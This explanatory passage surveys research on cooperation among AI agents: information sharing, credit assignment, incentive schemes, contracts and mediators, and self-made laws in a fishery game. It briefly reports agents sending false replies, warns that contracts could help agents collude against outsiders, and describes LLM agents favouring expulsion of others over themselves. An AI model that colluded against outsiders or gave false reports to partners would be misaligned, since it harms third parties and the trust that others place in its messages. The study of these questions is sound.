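Agents with no reason to lie may still pass on information badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, gave teams of language-model agents 180 tasks in which all members received the same reward. There were 60 tasks of each type:

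- **Menus with ratings.** Two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each sees roughly half of the ingredients in stock and one guest's ratings. A menu that needs more than the stock scores zero.
- **Menus with descriptions.** The agents see parts of the guests' written profiles instead of ratings, so they may lack some facts even after pooling everything.
- **Task allocation.** Three agents divide up to ten jobs. Each knows its own resources, such as time, and a fragment of the shared resources. Only the leader can settle the plan.

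The agents, all copies of one model, talked for up to six rounds. Their score is the percentage of the best possible reward they achieved. For comparison, a single copy received everyone's observations and decided alone. In task allocation, the researchers also had four of the models discuss the plan while every agent could see everything.

| Task allocation score | Separate views, discussion | Full view, one agent | Full view, discussion |
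|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The agents' separate views together contained all the facts they needed. With GPT-5.1, teams that had to share those facts in conversation scored 15 points lower than fully informed teams, and the gap was 34 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. Fully informed teams still fell short of 100, by 4.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 45 with GPT-4.1-mini. Since these teams also shared a reward, that shortfall has to come from reasoning.

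A model that can solve a problem may still be bad at sharing the information needed to solve it. On menus with ratings, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95 when one copy had all the information and 12 when two copies had to communicate. GPT-5.1 lost only a point on those menus, but it dropped from 91 to 56 on menus with descriptions, where 40% of its teams failed to produce a valid menu.

Some errors in sharing were false beliefs about the stock. On menus with ratings, the agents overestimated 36% to 56% of the quantities, depending on the model. These mistakes explained only about 8% of the variation in how far teams fell behind a single informed agent.

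The reasoning errors were more surprising, because some teams had a solver that could calculate the best plan from the agents' own estimates. The solver raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score in task allocation from 53 to 81. GPT-5.1's teams never adopted the solver's last plan exactly, and they scored 76 with their own plans, while the solver's would have scored 97 on average.

Discussion also caught mistakes, which is why fully informed teams beat fully informed single agents. In one case, an agent working alone noted that a job would bring a team member to seven units of time, over the limit of six, but assigned it anyway. When separate agents discussed the same task, that team member rejected a plan that exceeded its limits.

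Wang and colleagues used models from 2025 with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the scores probably understate what newer agents can do. A designer could also avoid many sharing errors, though not the reasoning errors, by having ordinary software broadcast each agent's readings. Broadcasting is easy for a stock list and harder for a camera feed over a weak radio link.

### Shared rewards and the problem of credit

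A shared reward ends the conflict of interest, because no agent can gain at the group's expense. But it also makes learning harder, because an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a drone is trying two routes, one of which adds 1 more to the group's total than the other. Each of the other drones adds an amount that varies independently from flight to flight, with a standard deviation of 2. In a group of n drones, the first drone has to fly each route about 32(n − 1) times before the expected difference is twice its standard error. That is 32 flights per route with two drones, 288 with ten and 3,168 with a hundred. Rewarding each drone with the group's average instead of the group's total does not help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise equally.

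When contributions simply add up, a marginal-contribution reward subtracts everything the others added, so the number of flights no longer grows with the group. But someone has to calculate what the group would have earned without the drone. In coverage this is easy, because only drones with overlapping areas matter and a drone can ask those neighbours where they are. In general, the calculation requires:

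- the value of the result to every member of the group;
- the actions of all agents whose effects interact with the drone's;
- a model of what would have happened in the drone's absence.

The model is usually the hardest part. In Cleanup, a game where apples stop growing unless someone removes waste, taking away one cleaner changes how many apples grow long afterwards and where the other agents look for them. A designer can run a simulation with and without the agent, or approximate the result by holding the other agents' actions fixed.

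Even two agents with a shared reward can fail to learn a good plan. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed.

| What each agent tried to maximise | Total reward per step | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
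| The average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Its own reward, with a dislike of inequality | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| A mix of altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

Agents that maximised the average had no conflict, yet they earned little more than half as much as the agents in the last row. In every run, one agent cleaned and the other only ate. These pairs got fewer apples from about the same amount of cleaning, though dividing the labour was not wrong in itself. Wei and colleagues mention a known "lazy agent" problem with shared rewards. Once one agent has learned a useful job, its partner's experiments mostly lower the joint reward, so the partner learns to do little.

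The agents in the last row valued their own expected future reward R and their partner's R′ by the formula

u = (αR^ρ + (1 − α)R′^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight α measures selfishness. With ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average. A smaller ρ gives more weight to whichever agent is worse off. With α = 0.5, rewards of 16 and 4 combine to 10 at ρ = 1 but only 9 at ρ = 0.5, while two rewards of 10 combine to 10 in both cases. The successful pairs used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent gave more weight to its partner's reward than to its own.

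More altruism made the agents clean more, and a stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without changing how much they did. At the most altruistic settings, both the work and the rewards became very unequal again, so the settings need tuning. The experiment involved only two agents, which had identical preferences and knew each other's rewards. They also rarely punished free-riders. A selfish agent from another owner could probably exploit them unless they used a conditional strategy of withdrawing cooperation from such a partner.

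### Incentives when the stakes change

Agents can also reward and penalise each other, but a fixed penalty stops working when the stakes grow. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so a fine of 3 outweighs the gain. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the gain is 20 and the same fine is too small to deter defection.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, instead calculate the penalty from the agents' current rewards:

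1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent out from its own.

Suppose drone 1 keeps defecting on a cooperator. It sends a 5, and its partner, whose payoff has averaged 0, replies with −5. The adjustment swaps their payoffs, leaving drone 1 with 0 and its partner with 5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, with 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. If all payoffs grow tenfold, so does the adjustment.

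The two payoffs swap completely only if the exploitation persists. A drone that defects once on a partner that has averaged 3 gets a reply of −2 and ends up with 3, the same as if it had cooperated.

Altmann and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. With constant rewards, it did about as well as MATE, an earlier scheme with fixed incentives. When rewards grew steadily, grew in steps, or shrank, cooperation hardly changed under the new method, but under MATE it fell in all but one combination of game and reward change. When rewards swung close to zero, cooperation under the new method dipped briefly and then recovered. These changes affected all agents equally, so the results do not cover cases where the task becomes more valuable to only one agent.

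The method depends on honest messages. Because the lowest reply counts, a single false reply can penalise an innocent agent. An agent could also opt out, neither sending its reward nor adjusting it, and keep the full reward of 5 from exploiting a cooperator. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding messages brings no stable advantage, and a partner that is still learning would learn to defect in response. But the exchange changes only the rewards that agents learn from, not what their owners earn, so an owner whose drone will meet partners that have stopped learning still has a reason to keep it out of the exchange.

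### Contracts and mediators for separately owned agents

A designer cannot change the rewards of drones that belong to other companies, but payments could have the same effect if somebody funded them. In the earlier example of four drones that share a map, a sweep lowers the payoff of the drone that flies it by 3 and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the four. If all fly, they earn 20 in total. Without one of the drones, the other three would earn 9 in total, so each drone's marginal contribution is 11. Raising every drone's payoff to 11 would take 44, so an outside sponsor would have to add 24.

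The owners can do better with a contract among themselves. If each owner pays 0.5 to every other drone that flies a sweep, a drone that flies receives 1.5 from the other three owners, which is more than the net 1 it loses by flying. Every drone therefore gains by flying, whatever the others do. When all four fly, the payments cancel out.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with three other arrangements, using language-model agents told to maximise their own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public good game, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The arrangements were:

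- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see their partners' recent records.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose its move according to a published plan. For example, the mediator may cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a partner that has delegated then brings 1, while delegating as well brings 3.
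- **Contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a defector must pay a cooperator 2.5, it keeps 2.5 of its 5, and the cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy.

Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of six agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Scores run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The researchers then simulated a population of users who switched to whichever agents earned more.

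| Arrangement | All agents equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, also records of the partner's partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between agents raised cooperation almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts, but reduced it when none of these was in place. The more cooperative agents lost users when there was no enforcement, whereas with enforcement the agents that lost users were mostly those that failed to understand when cooperation would benefit them.

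In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each. The agents still had to find the better equilibrium and expect their partners to do the same. A well-designed contract makes this easier because a player that has signed it no longer has to guess what the others will do. In the public good game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a suitable mediator. Extra records made agents with changing partners cooperate less, so more information again did not help agents that used it badly.

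Contracts can also shift payoffs from one player to another. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. They warn that the same arrangements could help agents collude against outsiders.

The strongest objection to contracts is that someone must verify the moves and collect the payments, and inspectors make mistakes, but those mistakes need not lower the drones' average payoff. Suppose an inspector wrongly reports a cooperating drone in 10% of rounds and correctly reports a defecting one in 60%. If a reported drone pays its partner 5, defecting raises its expected payments by 2.5 but gains it only 2. When both drones cooperate, each pays and receives an average of 0.5 a round, so both keep the full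 3. With the same error rates, drones that punished each other by defecting averaged at most 2.6, because defecting destroys value while a payment transfers it. The contract does require the inspector to identify which drone defected.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

Agents that could make binding rules would not need a designer to choose the arrangement. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested this in a version of GovSim, the game in which five agents harvest from a pool that doubles up to a limit. Here the pool is a fishery. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, draws on its savings if it catches fewer, and starves if they run out. Agents can propose laws as short programs, which a checker tests and the group votes on. The simulation enforces the laws that pass.

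Each percentage in the table comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models. A run counts as a success if the community lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if it has expelled members.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
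| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when there were enough fish, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When there were too few, restraint alone could not save everyone. In the smallest fishery, the catch eventually falls short by 7 fish a round, exactly what one agent needs. The group then has to lose a member or find food elsewhere.

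In the smallest fishery, giving groups a treasury of 100 units raised their success rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Turning on the models' extended reasoning raised success to the same rate, but all eleven groups that succeeded with it removed members.

Agents that could pass binding laws still did not agree on who should bear the burden. Across the three fisheries, 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent identified in the preview shown to voters, and only 1.6% of those proposals passed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when the preview named another agent as the victim, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

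The content of the preview also mattered. In a controlled test, Rehm presented agents with the same expulsion law in different forms. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program.

### Training with central information

Designers who control all the agents often train them with more information than the agents will have after training. This approach is called *centralised training with decentralised execution*. MAPPO, one of the methods in the drone simulations, gives the extra information to a critic network that evaluates each agent's choices during training.

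Agents keep the conventions they learn in training. For example, central training can teach two drones that cannot see each other to take different areas, so they don't have to agree on roles before each flight. The critic used in training can also help with credit assignment. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues proposed a critic that estimates how the joint reward would have changed if one agent had acted differently while the others' actions stayed the same.

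After training, agents lose any fact about the current situation that their own sensors and messages do not give them. Suppose a fire breaks out on the left or the right with equal odds, only drone 1 can see where, and the team earns 10 if both drones fly to it and 0 otherwise. The critic sees the fire in every training flight, but drone 2 will not see it afterwards. Drone 2 can do no better than always fly to the same side, so the team averages 5. A one-bit message from drone 1 would raise the average to 10.

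A better-informed critic does not remove a conflict of interest either. Altmann and colleagues point out that agents trained with central critics still optimise their own returns unless someone changes the rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, an accurate critic only helps a drone learn that defecting gives it a higher return.

Wei and colleagues object that central training scales badly to large groups, and that relying on one component with access to all information makes a system fragile and unrealistic. The fragility matters less if the critic is used only in a simulator, which already contains the full state, because the drones then fly without a central link. Scale remains a problem because the critic has to evaluate more combinations of actions as the group grows.

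Separate owners may also lack a common simulator and be unwilling to share their drones' data. Their drones may then learn conflicting conventions in separate training runs. If both have learned the role of drone 1, both fly to the better area and leave the other area uncovered. A message before take-off about who goes where would correct this, as long as neither drone would earn more reward by breaking the agreement.
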